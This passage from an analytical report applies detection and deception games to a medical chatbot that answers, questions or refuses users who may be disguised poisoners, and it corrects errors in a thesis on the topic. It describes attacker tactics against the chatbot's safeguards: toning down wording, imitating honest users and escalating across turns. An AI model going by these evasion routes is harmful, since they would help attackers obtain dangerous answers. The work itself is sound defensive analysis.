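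*Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) models disguise differently, as changes an attacker makes to a sequence of data, up to a fixed limit, to mislead a detector. The detector uses how often each symbol occurs. For long sequences, Tondi and colleagues find an attack that is best whatever the detector does, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the defender's strategy. The sequence could stand for a user's messages, and the limit for how far a poisoner can reword a question and still get a useful answer.

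They also describe a case in which the defender cannot make both kinds of error rarer at an exponential rate by collecting more data. This happens when the two sources of data are similar enough relative to the attacker's limit. For the chatbot, asking further questions would then be of limited use, and so would a larger reward for catching the attacker.

In their model the attacker may also alter honest data to cause false alarms. A security team would recognise this as flooding a detector with harmless traffic that looks suspicious. A chatbot attacker could similarly spread a suspicious phrase among honest users so that the phrase no longer indicates an attacker.

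### When the deceiver faces a detector

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) shows that a better detector is not always bad for a deceiver. In its game, a sender has one of two types and claims one of them, truthfully or not. A detector is more likely to raise an alarm after a false claim than after a true one. The receiver sees the claim and any alarm, then guesses the sender's type.

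In their main example the defender is the deceiver, as in the honeypot models by Carroll and Grosu and by Çeker and colleagues. The sender is a network defender whose computers are either production systems or honeypots, and the receiver is an attacker deciding whether to break in. The defender can simulate activity on a honeypot to make it look like a production system, or reduce the visible activity on a production system to make it look like a honeypot. The attacker has a detector that picks up signs of this manipulation.

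When one type of computer greatly outnumbers the other, the attacker ignores the detector and acts on the base rate alone. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, the attacker in the example takes alarms into account only if between 19% and 67% of the computers are honeypots. In equilibrium, both sides randomise within that range, and the two types of computer look alike outside it.

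When 10% of the computers are honeypots, an attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks every computer, while an attacker with a good detector acts on it and so sometimes withdraws from a production system. The defender is better off facing the good detector, because an attack on a production system does the defender much more harm than an attacker's withdrawal from a honeypot. When 40% are honeypots, the defender does best against the worst of the three detectors that Pawlick and colleagues compare.

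The balance between the detector's two error rates also affects how many claims are true. One detector might catch 90% of false claims and wrongly flag 30% of true ones, while another catches 70% and wrongly flags 10%. The gap between the rates is 60 percentage points for both. If the receiver's two possible mistakes are equally bad, and the base rate is in the range where both sides randomise, their formula implies that 75% of claims are true with the first detector and 25% with the second. In numerical experiments, the receiver did best with a detector whose two error rates were equal, so the detector that encourages the most honesty is not necessarily the most useful to the receiver.

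These percentages don't apply to a chatbot, because senders of both types in this game want the receiver to guess wrong, whereas a carer asking about sedatives wants the chatbot to guess right. A sender in the game may even tell the truth in the hope of a false alarm. In both settings, though, a detector affects behaviour only if its alarms can change the receiver's decision.

*Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) presents an earlier version of the honeypot game with an explicit detection reward. The defender earns one amount for observing an attack on a honeypot and a separate amount for avoiding an attack on a normal system. Without a detector, the attacker attacks everything when honeypots are scarce and nothing when they are common. In the paper's example, the defender's payoff jumps when the share of honeypots rises from 40% to 41%, because the attacker stops attacking.

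The attacker's payoffs, not the detection reward, determine how common honeypots must be to deter attacks. Once honeypots are that common, the defender no longer collects the reward because there are no attacks to observe. A defender with a large enough reward would therefore prefer to keep honeypots scarce enough that attacks continue.

### Moving first

Commitment helps the defender in the inspection game, as it does with a refusal policy. With c = 1, k = 10, b = 0 and g = f, as before, a defender who cannot commit inspects half the time and loses an average of 1 per encounter, half from inspections and half from successful attacks. If the defender instead commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time, and attackers can see this, they behave and the defender loses only about 0.5, all from inspections. Commitment also lets a larger penalty reduce the defender's loss. If f is nine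 times g, the defender needs to inspect only a little over 10% of encounters, and its loss falls to about 0.1.

A detection reward can partly replace commitment. Suppose a provider cannot commit, but gives its automated reviewer a credit of 10 for each attacker caught, although catching one brings no benefit beyond the harm averted. If attackers know this, the attack rate falls to 5%, and the provider's real loss falls from 1 to 0.75. As the credit increases, the loss approaches 0.5, the loss with commitment. The credit makes inspection worthwhile for the reviewer even when attacks are too rare to make it worthwhile for the provider. But if the provider pays human reviewers the same amount as a cash bonus, the bonuses average 0.25 per encounter, which cancels the saving.

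Rewarding detection can be harmful when the defender moves first. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, found that when the inspector moves first, stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations. The two-by-two game shows one way this can happen. Suppose b is 20 and the defender chooses the inspection rate that maximises its payoff, including the reward. Inspecting slightly more than half the time deters attacks and gives the defender about −0.5. If it inspects slightly less than half the time, the attacker attacks in every encounter, but the defender catches almost half of the attacks and earns 20 for each, which brings its payoff to about +4.5. The defender therefore chooses the lower rate. If the reward reflects no real benefit, the defender actually loses about 5.5.

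In general, the defender prefers to attract attacks when bg is greater than kf. When g equals f, this happens if the reward for detection is larger than the harm from a successful attack. A provider that can commit to a policy should therefore be careful about including a reward for catches in the objective it uses to choose that policy.

### Attackers who imitate another type

A defender deciding which strategy to commit to could try to estimate attackers' gains and losses from their behaviour, but an attacker who knows this can act as if they had different preferences.

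Suppose a provider can review conversations about sedatives or about pesticides, but not both at once. A successful attack on either topic causes a harm of 10, and a review always stops it. The attacker values an answer about sedatives at 3 and one about pesticides at 1, and gets nothing if stopped. If the provider knew these values, it would review sedatives just under 75% of the time. The attacker would still slightly prefer to ask about sedatives and would succeed in about a quarter of attempts, for an average harm of about 2.5.

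Now suppose the provider has to learn the attacker's preferences by trying different review rates. The attacker pretends to value both topics equally by always asking about the one with fewer reviews, so the provider divides its reviews evenly. The attacker can then ask about sedatives every time without giving itself away, since somebody who valued the topics equally would have no reason to prefer pesticides. It succeeds half the time, which raises its average gain from 0.75 to 1.5 and doubles the average harm to 5.

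Imitation lowers the attacker's payoff while the provider is still experimenting. If the provider tries reviewing questions about sedatives 60% of the time, the imitating attacker has to ask about pesticides, for an expected gain of 0.6 instead of the 1.2 from asking about sedatives. An attacker who expects to return often can accept this loss, but one who needs a single answer probably cannot.

Gan and colleagues (2019) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019 to 2022) studied imitative attackers of this kind in Stackelberg security games. In the example, a provider that knew nothing about the attacker's preferences and wanted to limit the worst case would also choose the even split, so the provider gains nothing from learning. Imitation cannot leave the provider worse off than this while the attacker keeps up the pretence, because the provider gets the payoff it expected against the imitated type,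 which is at least as good as its worst-case guarantee. An attacker can do more damage by dropping the pretence after the provider has settled on a policy. If the attacker had pretended to care only about pesticides, the provider would review nothing else, and every later question about sedatives would succeed.

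## A medical chatbot that answers, asks or refuses

Bimaj's thesis, completed in April 2026, appears to be the most direct application of these models to a chatbot. It defines a game with payoffs, derives cut-offs for answering, asking and refusing, and builds them into a working medical chatbot. It is a master's thesis and has not been peer reviewed, and some of its formulas and descriptions contradict one another. The contradictions matter beyond the thesis because anyone who adds clarifying questions to such a game must decide what a question is worth and how attackers will reply.

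The thesis follows a series of games about false data that its supervisor, Leonardo Badia, developed with colleagues. *A Game of Age of Incorrect Information Against an Adversary* (Bonagura, Panzieri and colleagues, 2023) and *Strategic Interaction Over Age of Incorrect Information for False Data Injection* (Bonagura, Panzieri and colleagues, 2025) describe a game in which one player sends correct measurements to a receiver and an adversary injects false ones. The sender wants wrong information corrected quickly, the adversary wants it to persist, and both incur a penalty for acting. *Medical Self-Reporting With Adversarial Data Injection Modeled via Game Theory* (Badia, Bonagura and colleagues, 2024) makes the sender a patient who reports health data to a hospital and sometimes makes mistakes.

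The receiver in these games never asks a question. Bimaj traces the idea of questioning a user over several rounds to *On the Anarchy of Multiple False Data Injectors* (Badia and Marchioro, 2025), which compares attackers who act independently with those who coordinate. Bimaj takes from it the view that a single well-timed attack may be harder to detect than several uncoordinated ones, and hopes that repeated questions will gradually expose a lone attacker.

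### The tree and its refusal threshold

The game takes the form of a tree, which begins with either an attacker (with probability p) or an honest user. The chatbot can ask for clarification up to three times before it allows or refuses the request. Its payoffs are:

| | The user is an attacker | The user is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow at once** | −k | +r |
| **Refuse at once** | +k | −r |
| **Decide after one question** | Δ₁k | Δ₁r |
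| **Decide after two questions** | Δ₂k | Δ₂r |

An attacker gains k from an immediate answer, an honest user gains r, and neither gains anything from a refusal. Payoffs shrink as the conversation gets longer because the factors Δ₁ and Δ₂ lie between 0 and 1, with Δ₂ smaller than Δ₁. The chatbot also gets a reward, set by a third factor, Δ₃, for identifying a disguised attacker.

The expected payoffs of allowing and refusing, (1 − p)r − pk and pk − (1 − p)r, are equal when (1 − p)r = pk, so the refusal threshold is

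r / (r + k).

As in the earlier example with credits and penalties for both types, the double counting cancels out.

In the implemented chatbot, r is 2 and k is 1, so the threshold is two-thirds. A chatbot with no questions left would answer a user with a 60% probability of being an attacker. Bimaj describes these values as realistic, but they make the benefit of serving one user twice the harm of a successful attack. Bimaj also classes r > k as a setting that favours usability over safety. That setting is hard to defend for questions about lethal doses. If k were twenty times r, as in the earlier examples, the threshold would be under 5%.

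### The worked example

To find out when the chatbot should ask a question, Bimaj sets the cost of asking, c, at 0.05, Δ₁ at 0.7 and Δ₂ at 0.2, and describes the two factors as heuristic. The formula for asking a first question is

(1 − p)Δ₁k + pΔ₁r − c,

and the one for a second question has Δ₂ in place of Δ₁. Bimaj plots the expected payoffs of the four actions against p and reads the cut-offs from the points where the lines cross. The chatbot answers below 0.39, asks between 0.39 and 0.79, and refuses from 0.79 upwards. Once it has no questions left, it answers below 0.65.

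The formula contains an error. It multiplies the probability of an honest user by k, the payoff for attackers, and the probability of an attacker by r, the payoff for honest users. With the terms matched to their types, it would be

(1 − p)Δ₁r + pΔ₁k − c.

Solving for the crossing points gives the values in the last two columns below, which are recalculations and do not appear in the thesis:

| The best action changes from | Stated cut-off | Formulas as printed | Terms matched to types |
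|---|---|---|---|
| Answering to asking a first question | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Answering to refusing | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Asking a second question to refusing | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Asking a first question to refusing | none | never | 0.91 |

The stated cut-offs differ from the printed formulas by at most 0.03, about the error expected from reading a graph by eye. The swapped terms are a more serious problem. As printed, the value of a first question rises with p and is highest when the user is certain to be an attacker, even though there is then nothing left to find out. Asking a known attacker a question is worth 1.35 and refusing one is worth 1, so under these formulas the chatbot should never refuse a first message. With the terms matched, a first question is the best action when p is between about 0.28 and 0.91.

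The upper cut-off of 0.79 comes from comparing refusal with a second question, but the chatbot also applies it to the first message, when a first question is still available and worth more. For a user with p = 0.85, the matched formula gives expected payoffs of about 0.76 for asking and 0.55 for refusing. The implemented chatbot refuses this user, contrary to Bimaj's rule of choosing the action with the highest expected payoff.

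These cut-offs also depend heavily on k and r. If k were 20 and r were 1, with the other numbers unchanged, the matched formula would have the chatbot ask when p is between about 1% and 21% and refuse when p is higher. It would therefore refuse the user at p = 35%, whom the implemented chatbot answers outright.

### What a clarifying question is worth

The thesis uses three different formulas for clarification. In the worked example, Bimaj multiplies the payoffs by the factors, but in the general description of the model he adds the factors to the payoffs. The range of probabilities in which asking is supposed to be best comes from a third formula, which matches the terms to the right types but leaves out c. The table compares the three formulas for k = 1, r = 2 and a factor of 0.7, with c = 0.05 where it appears. The ranges are again recalculations.

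| Payoff of asking | Where asking is best |
|---|---|
| p(k + Δ) + (1 − p)(r + Δ) − c | At every p |
| Δ[pk + (1 − p)r] | 0.26 to 0.92 |
| (1 − p)Δk + pΔr − c | 0.36 to 1 |

Adding the factor cannot be right if Δ is positive. A chatbot that knew every user's type from the start would get an average payoff of pk + (1 − p)r, and asking a question cannot yield more than that. With these numbers, the formula with the added factor gives a value 0.65 above this limit.

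Part of the confusion arises because Δ has two meanings. In the tree, it represents delay, so a lower value means more of the payoff has been lost through waiting. But c is also a penalty for the burden of asking, so delay may count twice. In the derivation of the range, Δ represents reliability, and a value of 0.9 means the chatbot still makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

If Δ is reliability, multiplying by it overstates the value of a question. A wrong decision in this game loses k or r, so a chatbot that decides correctly 90% of the time earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the full payoff. With k = 1 and r = 2, this correction narrows the range of probabilities in which asking is the best choice from 10–97% to 18–95%. The factor of 0.2 for a second question cannot be a reliability, since the chatbot would then be wrong four times out of five.

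A better approach is to give the question no payoff of its own and to derive its value from the decision that follows. Suppose that the chatbot asks one question, refuses if the reply is suspicious and answers if it is not. Write d for the share of attackers who give a suspicious reply and e for the share of honest users who do. The expected payoff of asking is then

p(2d − 1)k + (1 − p)(1 − 2e)r − c.

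With Bimaj's values of k, r and c, the chatbot should ask when p is between about 13% and 94%, if 90% of attackers and 5% of honest users give suspicious replies, the same rates as in the earlier detector example. If only half of attackers give suspicious replies, the range shrinks to 21–78%. If attackers reply exactly as honest users do, the chatbot should never ask, because the reply carries no information and asking lowers the payoff by c. Asking is worthwhile at some value of p only if attackers give suspicious replies at least 4 percentage points more often than honest users.

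A fixed factor of 0.7 does not account for how attackers reply. A poisoner who has prepared a story about a sick relative could make the first question worthless, but the chatbot would still value it at 0.7.

Instructions to a language model can express the same idea without numbers. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes "clarify-first" prompts. One version tells the model to answer clearly safe requests, refuse clearly harmful ones, and ask a single question if an ambiguity affects safety. Another allows a question only if the missing context could change the decision. A question has value in the formula above under the same condition, but here the model has to judge whether a reply would be believable.

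### Where the probabilities come from

The implemented chatbot is a modified version of Clinical-ChatBot, an open-source program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 and retrieves passages from clinical documents. When a message arrives, the modified program looks for a similar query in a stored dataset, estimates p and applies the cut-offs. Bimaj does not explain what happens if no stored query is similar enough, which matters because an attacker can choose unusual wording.

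The thesis gives conflicting accounts of where the queries in its dataset came from and who scored them. According to the chapter's opening, the dataset combines 10,000 real queries from a public collection of patients' questions with potentially adversarial medical queries from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, and ChatGPT scored 2,000 of the queries from 0 (honest) to 1 (attacker-like). According to a later passage, ChatGPT generated the 2,000 queries, a Python program created another 8,000 from existing data, and a person assigned each score by hand.

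Bimaj divided the 2,000 scored queries into 1,600 for training a classifier and 400 for testing it. The classifier is a simple one. It weights each word by how often it occurs in a query and how rare it is elsewhere, and uses logistic regression to sort queries into three categories. The results on the test queries were:

| Category | Precision | Recall | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0.922 | 0.566 | 83 |
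| Clarify | 0.805 | 0.936 | 203 |
| Honest | 0.912 | 0.904 | 114 |

Precision is the share of queries placed in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of a category's queries that the classifier finds. The figures for attackers correspond to 51 flagged queries, 47 of them flagged correctly, and 36 attacker queries that the classifier missed.

These misses are less serious than the recall of 57% suggests. The totals in the table imply that at least 35 of the 36 were in the clarify category, so the chatbot would have questioned their senders and immediately answered at most one. The test did not cover how the senders would reply to questions, so it does not show whether questioning would have stopped them.

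The bigger limitation is that the data cannot show whether the system detects disguised attackers, because nobody knows what the people behind the queries intended. The labels come from scores that ChatGPT or a person gave to the wording, and the test measures how well the classifier reproduces those labels. If a poisoner wrote exactly like a carer, the scorer would call the query honest, the classifier would agree, and the result would count as a success.

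Bimaj then ran the classifier on the full dataset. It labelled 5,311 queries as clarify, 2,863 as honest and 1,897 as attacker, a total of 10,071 rather than the stated 10,000. The chatbot would therefore question 53% of senders and immediately answer only 28%. If most of the queries came from ordinary patients, as the opening account suggests, most of the people questioned or refused would be honest.

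Bimaj suggests that the clarify category is as large as it is partly because attackers choose milder queries to avoid detection. But nobody wrote these queries in response to this chatbot, so they are not evidence of how attackers would adapt to it.

### Attackers who choose milder queries

The thesis does discuss separately how attackers adapt. Bimaj plots the "maliciousness" scores of the queries that attackers choose when 10%, 40% or 70% of users are attackers. Attackers choose milder queries when they make up a larger share of users. Bimaj argues that they have little reason to hide when the chatbot's estimate of that share is low, and become careful as the estimate rises.

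This is plausible for a chatbot that uses Bayes' rule. With a refusal threshold of two-thirds and 10% attackers, the chatbot should refuse a message only if attackers are at least 18 times as likely as honest users to send it. With 40% attackers, it should refuse if they are at least three times as likely to send it. With 70%, it should refuse even a message that honest users are slightly more likely to send. An attacker who could ask almost anything when 10% of users are attackers would therefore have to choose words carefully when 40% are.

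The implemented chatbot, however, would not give attackers this reason to change. It uses a query's score as p and compares it with fixed cut-offs, so a query that scores 0.35 gets an answer whether attackers make up 10% of users or 70%. Bimaj states Bayes' rule but does not estimate how often each type of user sends each message, which the rule requires. The thesis also does not explain how the curves were calculated, so they are better read as an illustration of the argument than as a result.

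The same applies to two curves for the probability of a harmful or incorrect answer. This probability rises mainly at high maliciousness scores when the attacker is naive, but starts to rise at lower scores when the attacker is strategic, because mild wording may disguise a dangerous request. This fits the theory, but Bimaj does not report any grading of the chatbot's actual answers.

In the thesis, Bimaj makes two opposite claims about conversations with several questions. One figure shows attackers starting with mild queries and moving to more malicious ones, as if testing what the chatbot would allow. According to the next figure's caption, queries become less malicious over time because attackers grow more cautious. Bimaj treats both as possible strategies but does not say when an attacker would prefer one to the other.

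The answer may lie in another contradiction, about what the chatbot does at the last stage. In one passage it answers if the score is below 0.65, and in another only if the score is below 0.39. Suppose an attacker wants the answer to a query that scores 0.6. If the final cut-off is 0.65, the chatbot asks twice and then answers, so the attacker can succeed by persisting, starting with something mild and finishing with the real request. If the final cut-off is 0.39, the query fails at every stage, and the attacker has to make it milder.

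An attacker could probably get an answer by toning down the question, because the chatbot seems to score each message separately. In Bimaj's example, the chatbot asks for clarification after a question that scores 0.56, then refuses when the user's next message scores 0.9. If the messages had scored 0.7 and then 0.2, it would presumably have answered. If the chatbot combined the evidence from both messages, a milder second message would do less to offset a suspicious first one.

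### The missing equilibrium

Bimaj identifies perfect Bayesian equilibrium as the right solution concept for the game but does not solve for one. The thesis derives the chatbot's best action for a given p and describes how attackers might react only in words, so its policy is a decision rule rather than an equilibrium strategy.

The Padua group had solved a game with a similar uncertainty in *Ambiguous Data Injection Impacting Age of Incorrect Information* (Badia, Bonagura and colleagues, 2025). In that game, a controller receives data from an outside source that may be a helper or an attacker. They find a single equilibrium and compute it numerically. As the controller becomes more confident that the source is a helper, it takes fewer measurements of its own, and the source becomes more active whichever type it is. An attacker does especially well when attackers are rare, because the controller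 is not expecting one. Both types react in much the same way, so the source's behaviour reveals little about its type, except when the controller can change how quickly the monitored system drifts.

An equilibrium of Bimaj's game is easy to find if honest users always write harmless-looking messages. An attacker who receives an immediate answer gains k with or without a disguise, so every attacker may as well use one. The chatbot then cannot tell attackers from honest users by their messages. If attackers can also reply to questions as honest users would, the chatbot loses c by asking and learns nothing, so it never asks for clarification, the main feature of the thesis. It answers everybody when fewer than two-thirds of users are attackers, and refuses everybody when more are.

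Clarification could still help if attacking carried a penalty, as it does in the earlier data-injection games, where the penalty can deter the adversary. In the medical self-reporting game, Badia and colleagues set the patient's penalty per report at 1 and find that, when 10% of the patient's reports are wrong, the adversary gives up if its own penalty exceeds about 2.46. When 30% are wrong, a penalty of about 1.42 is enough, because the patient's mistakes already do much of the damage the adversary wants.

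Questions in Bimaj's tree scale down an attacker's gain from k to 0.7k and then to 0.2k, but never to zero, so an attacker who can answer them has no reason to leave. Adding a fixed effort for each reply could provide one. With k = 1 and r = 2, an attacker facing a second question can still gain 0.2, and an honest user 0.4. If replying took effort worth 0.3 to either of them, the attacker would leave and the honest user would stay. But this works only because honest users in the tree gain twice as much from an answer as attackers do, and a determined poisoner may well want the answer more than a carer does.

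## How much identifying a disguised attacker should count

In Bimaj's tree, the chatbot receives Δ₃k instead of k when it identifies a disguised attacker, and Δ₃ is always greater than 1. In this report's notation, the detection reward b is (Δ₃ − 1)k.

The thesis gives Δ₃ no value and never uses it again, so the formulas for the expected payoff of answering, asking or refusing and the chatbot's cut-offs of 0.39, 0.65 and 0.79 do not depend on it. It is also unclear when the chatbot would earn this reward. If it does so only after a third question, as the subscript suggests, its payoff when facing an attacker falls to 0.2k after two questions and then jumps above k after three. The chatbot would then have a reason to prolong the conversation, although Bimaj treats delay as a disadvantage everywhere else in the tree.

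### Putting the reward back

The following test does not appear in the thesis. Suppose the chatbot is certain that the user is an attacker. If it refuses at once, it gets k. If it asks questions instead, it loses c, and the questions identify the attacker with probability q. The chatbot then refuses and gets Δ₃k. Otherwise the attacker's replies persuade it to answer, and it loses k. The expected payoff of questioning is

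qΔ₃k − (1 − q)k − c,

which is higher than k when

q > (2 + c/k) / (1 + Δ₃).

With Bimaj's values of k = 1 and c = 0.05, and with Δ₃ = 1.5, for example, questioning has a higher expected payoff than refusing only if q exceeds 0.82. If questions identify 90% of attackers, the expected payoff is 1.2 for questioning and 1 for refusing. The chatbot would therefore question 100 people it already knew to be poisoners and give ten of them the answer, even though it had nothing to learn from questioning them.

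A chatbot that uses Bayes' rule would still ask a question when it is already certain about a user, even though the reply could not change its assessment. It would then refuse, count this as an identification and receive a payoff of 1.45 instead of 1. The implemented chatbot seems to score each message separately, so a mild reply could undo its certainty.

The reward also distorts decisions about users whose type is uncertain. Suppose again that 90% of attackers and 5% of honest users give suspicious replies. Without a detection reward, the chatbot should ask when p is between about 13% and 94%. With a reward of Δ₃ = 1.5, it should ask whenever p is above about 10%, so it would never refuse a first message.

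### What it is worth to know the type

Decision theory has a standard way to value a question, which needs no separate reward. The value of information is the best expected payoff with the information minus the best expected payoff without it. A chatbot that knew the user's type would answer every honest user and refuse every attacker. With k = 1 and r = 2, the payoffs are:

| p | Best choice without knowing the type | Its expected payoff | Expected payoff when the type is known | Value of knowing |
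|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Allow | 1.70 | 1.90 | 0.20 |
| 2/3 | Either | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.95 | Refuse | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | Refuse | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing whether the user is an attacker is most valuable at the refusal threshold, where the chatbot is most likely to regret its choice, and has no value when the chatbot is already certain. An expected detection reward instead rises with p, the probability that the user is an attacker, and is largest at p = 1, where the information has no value.

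In general, the value of knowing the type is twice the smaller of pk and (1 − p)r. The factor of two comes from double counting in the thesis's payoffs, which makes every question appear twice as valuable as it is. Bimaj counts the cost of a question only once, so the chatbot asks questions too readily even without a detection reward.

Asking a question is worth less than knowing for certain whether the user is an attacker. With the same reply rates as before, a question at p = 2/3 is worth 1.13 out of a possible 1.33, before subtracting the payoff lost by asking. At p = 0.1 it is worth nothing, because even a suspicious reply would only raise p to 2/3, the refusal threshold, where refusing is no better than answering.

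These values take the attackers' behaviour as given. Once attackers adapt, even an accurate detector can be worthless, as in the earlier equilibrium with disguised attackers. Comparing whole games can account for this adaptation. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* (Shahin, Maghanaki and Chen, 2026) compares a network that uses decoys with an otherwise identical network without them. It defines the value of deception as the difference between the defender's equilibrium payoffs in the two games, and derives break-even conditions that determine when decoys are too expensive or too easy to recognise to be worthwhile.

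Shahin and colleagues also argue that the number of alerts or blocked attacks is a poor measure of deception. The inspection game showed that it is a poor measure of detection too. An operator could instead compare harm and service between a version of the chatbot game in which it acts on identifications and one in which it does not.

### Deriving the reward from later attacks

Refusing a request stops one attempt, but identifying the attacker may also stop later ones, because the operator can close the account. Suppose a banned attacker would otherwise have made five more attempts, each with a 20% chance of success. The ban then prevents one successful attack on average, which is worth k. Adding this to the k for refusing the current request gives 2k, so Δ₃ = 2. If only one ban in five works, because most attackers open another account, a ban is worth 0.2k on average and Δ₃ = 1.2.

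These values include the later harm once, but the thesis's payoffs include the harm of the current attack twice. Counting both harms the same way would give 3 and 1.4.

The calculation also assumes that every successful attack does new harm. This is reasonable for somebody who asks about a different drug each time, but a poisoner may need only one answer. In the poisoner's case, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 67%, so a ban that holds would be worth 0.67k and Δ₃ would be 1.67. A ban is worth even less if the chatbot's other defences are good. If each of the five attempts had only a 2% chance of success, a ban would prevent an average of 0.1 successful attacks, and Δ₃ would be 1.1. An operator therefore has to revise Δ₃ whenever the refusal policy improves, because each improvement lowers the value of a ban.

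The later harm has to be calculated separately because the payoffs in the tree credit the chatbot for blocked attacks, and so would count the later attacks as a net gain. Five later attempts, of which four fail, would earn the chatbot 3k, so banning the attacker would lower its payoff by that amount.

Deriving the reward this way also removes the problem with the known attacker. The benefit comes from the ban rather than the question, and the operator can ban a known attacker at once. Refusing and banning is then worth 2k, while asking first is worth at most 2k − c. Questions are useful only when the operator is not yet sure enough to ban the user.

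### Honest users identified as attackers

How sure the operator should be that a user is an attacker depends on what happens if it is wrong. In Bimaj's tree, the factors Δ₁ and Δ₂ apply to both types of user, but honest users have no equivalent of Δ₃. Wrongly identifying a carer as a poisoner therefore lowers the chatbot's payoff by no more than refusing one request would, even if the carer loses their account.

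Write w for the additional loss when the operator bans an honest user, on top of the loss from the refusal. Banning somebody as well as refusing the request is worthwhile when pb is greater than (1 − p)w, that is, when p is above

w / (w + b).

Suppose that k is 20 and r is 1, as in several earlier examples, with each counted once. If a ban prevents one successful attack, b is 20. If an honest user who loses the account would have received five more useful answers, w is 5. The operator should then refuse a request when p is above 5%, but ban the user only when p is above 20%. If only one in five bans on attackers holds, b falls to 4 and the threshold for a ban rises to 56%. (This assumes that honest users do not open new accounts, and they probably have less practice at it than attackers.)

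In the earlier example with 10,000 users, the detector flagged 90 of the 100 attackers and 495 honest users. A flagged user's 15% chance of being an attacker is enough for a refusal but not for a ban. Now suppose the chatbot asks each flagged user a question. If the reply rates are the same as before, and independent of the first flag, 81 of the attackers and about 25 of the honest users arouse suspicion again. The two possible policies for bans compare as follows:

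| | Attackers banned | Honest users banned | Later harm averted | Later service lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban every flagged user** | 90 | 495 | 1,800 | 2,475 | −675 |
| **Ban only after a suspicious reply** | 81 | 25 | 1,620 | 124 | +1,496 |

An operator that left out w would count only the harm averted, and would prefer to ban every flagged user. Its calculated payoff would rise even if it banned the 9,415 users whom the detector did not flag, because ten of them are attackers. Banning them would avert harm worth 200 but lose service worth about 47,000.

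Questioning flagged users is worth more when the operator can ban them, even with no reward for asking. If the operator can only refuse, questioning flagged users and answering those who reply innocently yields about 0.5 more per question than refusing them all. If the operator can also ban, the difference is about 3.1, because the replies show which users are worth banning. Both figures leave out any loss from asking, and both depend on attackers revealing themselves in their replies.

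Five lost answers may also be too low a value for w. A banned patient who had relied on the chatbot every day would lose more than that, and any appeal would take up staff time.

### Paying for intelligence

Identifying a disguised attacker may teach the defender how attacks work, which is useful beyond that particular attacker. This is the strongest argument for rewarding detection directly. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, model a defender who runs a honeynet, a network of honeypots that imitates a real system. Ordinary defences can pick up details such as an attacker's internet address, which the attacker can easily change. A defender who watches an attacker at work in a honeynet can learn about tools and methods that are harder to replace.

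The example honeynet has eleven honeypots. Whenever the attacker reaches a new one, the defender can eject the attacker, only record what happens, or engage the attacker at a low or high level, for example by generating realistic traffic. The defender earns an investigation reward for as long as the attacker stays, minus the cost of the engagement. Later rewards count for less because there is less left to learn and the information goes out of date.

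Huang and Zhu weigh this reward against three risks. The attacker may recognise the honeynet, and then leave or behave misleadingly. The attacker may also use a honeypot as a base for breaking into the real system, because the defender can't block all outgoing traffic without revealing the honeynet. Finally, engaging the attacker may take more resources than the information is worth.

In the example, the defender's best policy is to use resource-intensive high-level engagement only at the imitation database, the attacker's main target. At the three honeypots that connect to the real system, the defender uses low-level engagement, partly to make an escape less likely. In the long run, the attacker has a 91% probability of being in the honeynet and a 41% probability of being at the database. Huang and Zhu conclude that the investigation reward justifies a small risk of escape.

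A chatbot that questions a known attacker takes a similar risk, but the defender of a honeynet has a better reason to take it. A honeynet has no legitimate users, so the defender already knows that the visitor is an attacker and is rewarded for learning something else. Δ₃ rewards the chatbot for learning the user's type, even when the chatbot already knows it.

A chatbot is also in a worse position than a honeypot to collect intelligence. Most of its users are honest, so any attempt to keep suspicious users talking will burden carers as well. A honeypot can offer an intruder worthless data, whereas a chatbot that answers a dosing question gives away real information. It could give a suspected poisoner a vague or false answer, but a false answer about sedatives could be dangerous if the user is a carer.

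The size of the investigation reward matters a great deal, but Huang and Zhu do not explain how to estimate it for their 2019 model. They acknowledge that a real defender would not know it in advance. In their simulations, a learning algorithm gets close to the correct values after about 400 steps. In practice, each step would be a real attacker's move, and the defender would risk an escape while still learning.

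As a rough limit, if keeping a known attacker talking carries a 10% risk that the chatbot gives away the answer, what the operator learns has to be worth more than a tenth of the harm from a successful attack, plus the cost of the conversation. The first would-be poisoner to pose as a night nurse might meet this condition, because the operator could teach its detector to recognise the story. A fixed reward for each detection ignores that the hundredth attacker to use that story would teach the detector almost nothing, at the same risk.

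Some models do use a fixed reward. In *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the defender a set payoff for each attack on a honeypot, because the system is unharmed and can collect information about the attacker. The payoff is larger for a honeypot that looks busy, because it yields more information. An attack on a real computer lowers the defender's payoff by a multiple of the same amount, which makes the value of information relative to damage explicit.

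However, the attacker in this model loses whatever the defender gains, which causes the problem with zero-sum payoffs described earlier. Suppose that real computers look busy half the time, that a successful attack on a busy one is worth 10 to the attacker, and that each attack reduces the attacker's payoff by 1. According to Xu and colleagues' formula, if the intelligence from a busy honeypot is worth 2 to the defender, attackers attack every computer as long as honeypots make up no more than 60% of the network. If the intelligence is worth 5, the limit falls to 43%. So in the model, a defender who makes better use of the intelligence deters attackers, even though they may never find out how it is used.

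### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

An operator might also reward detection to help a chatbot learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. If the chatbot receives a reward only at the end of a conversation, it may need many conversations to discover that an early question was useful. An extra reward for identifying an attacker could speed this up, but the chatbot might then learn to pursue identification for its own sake.

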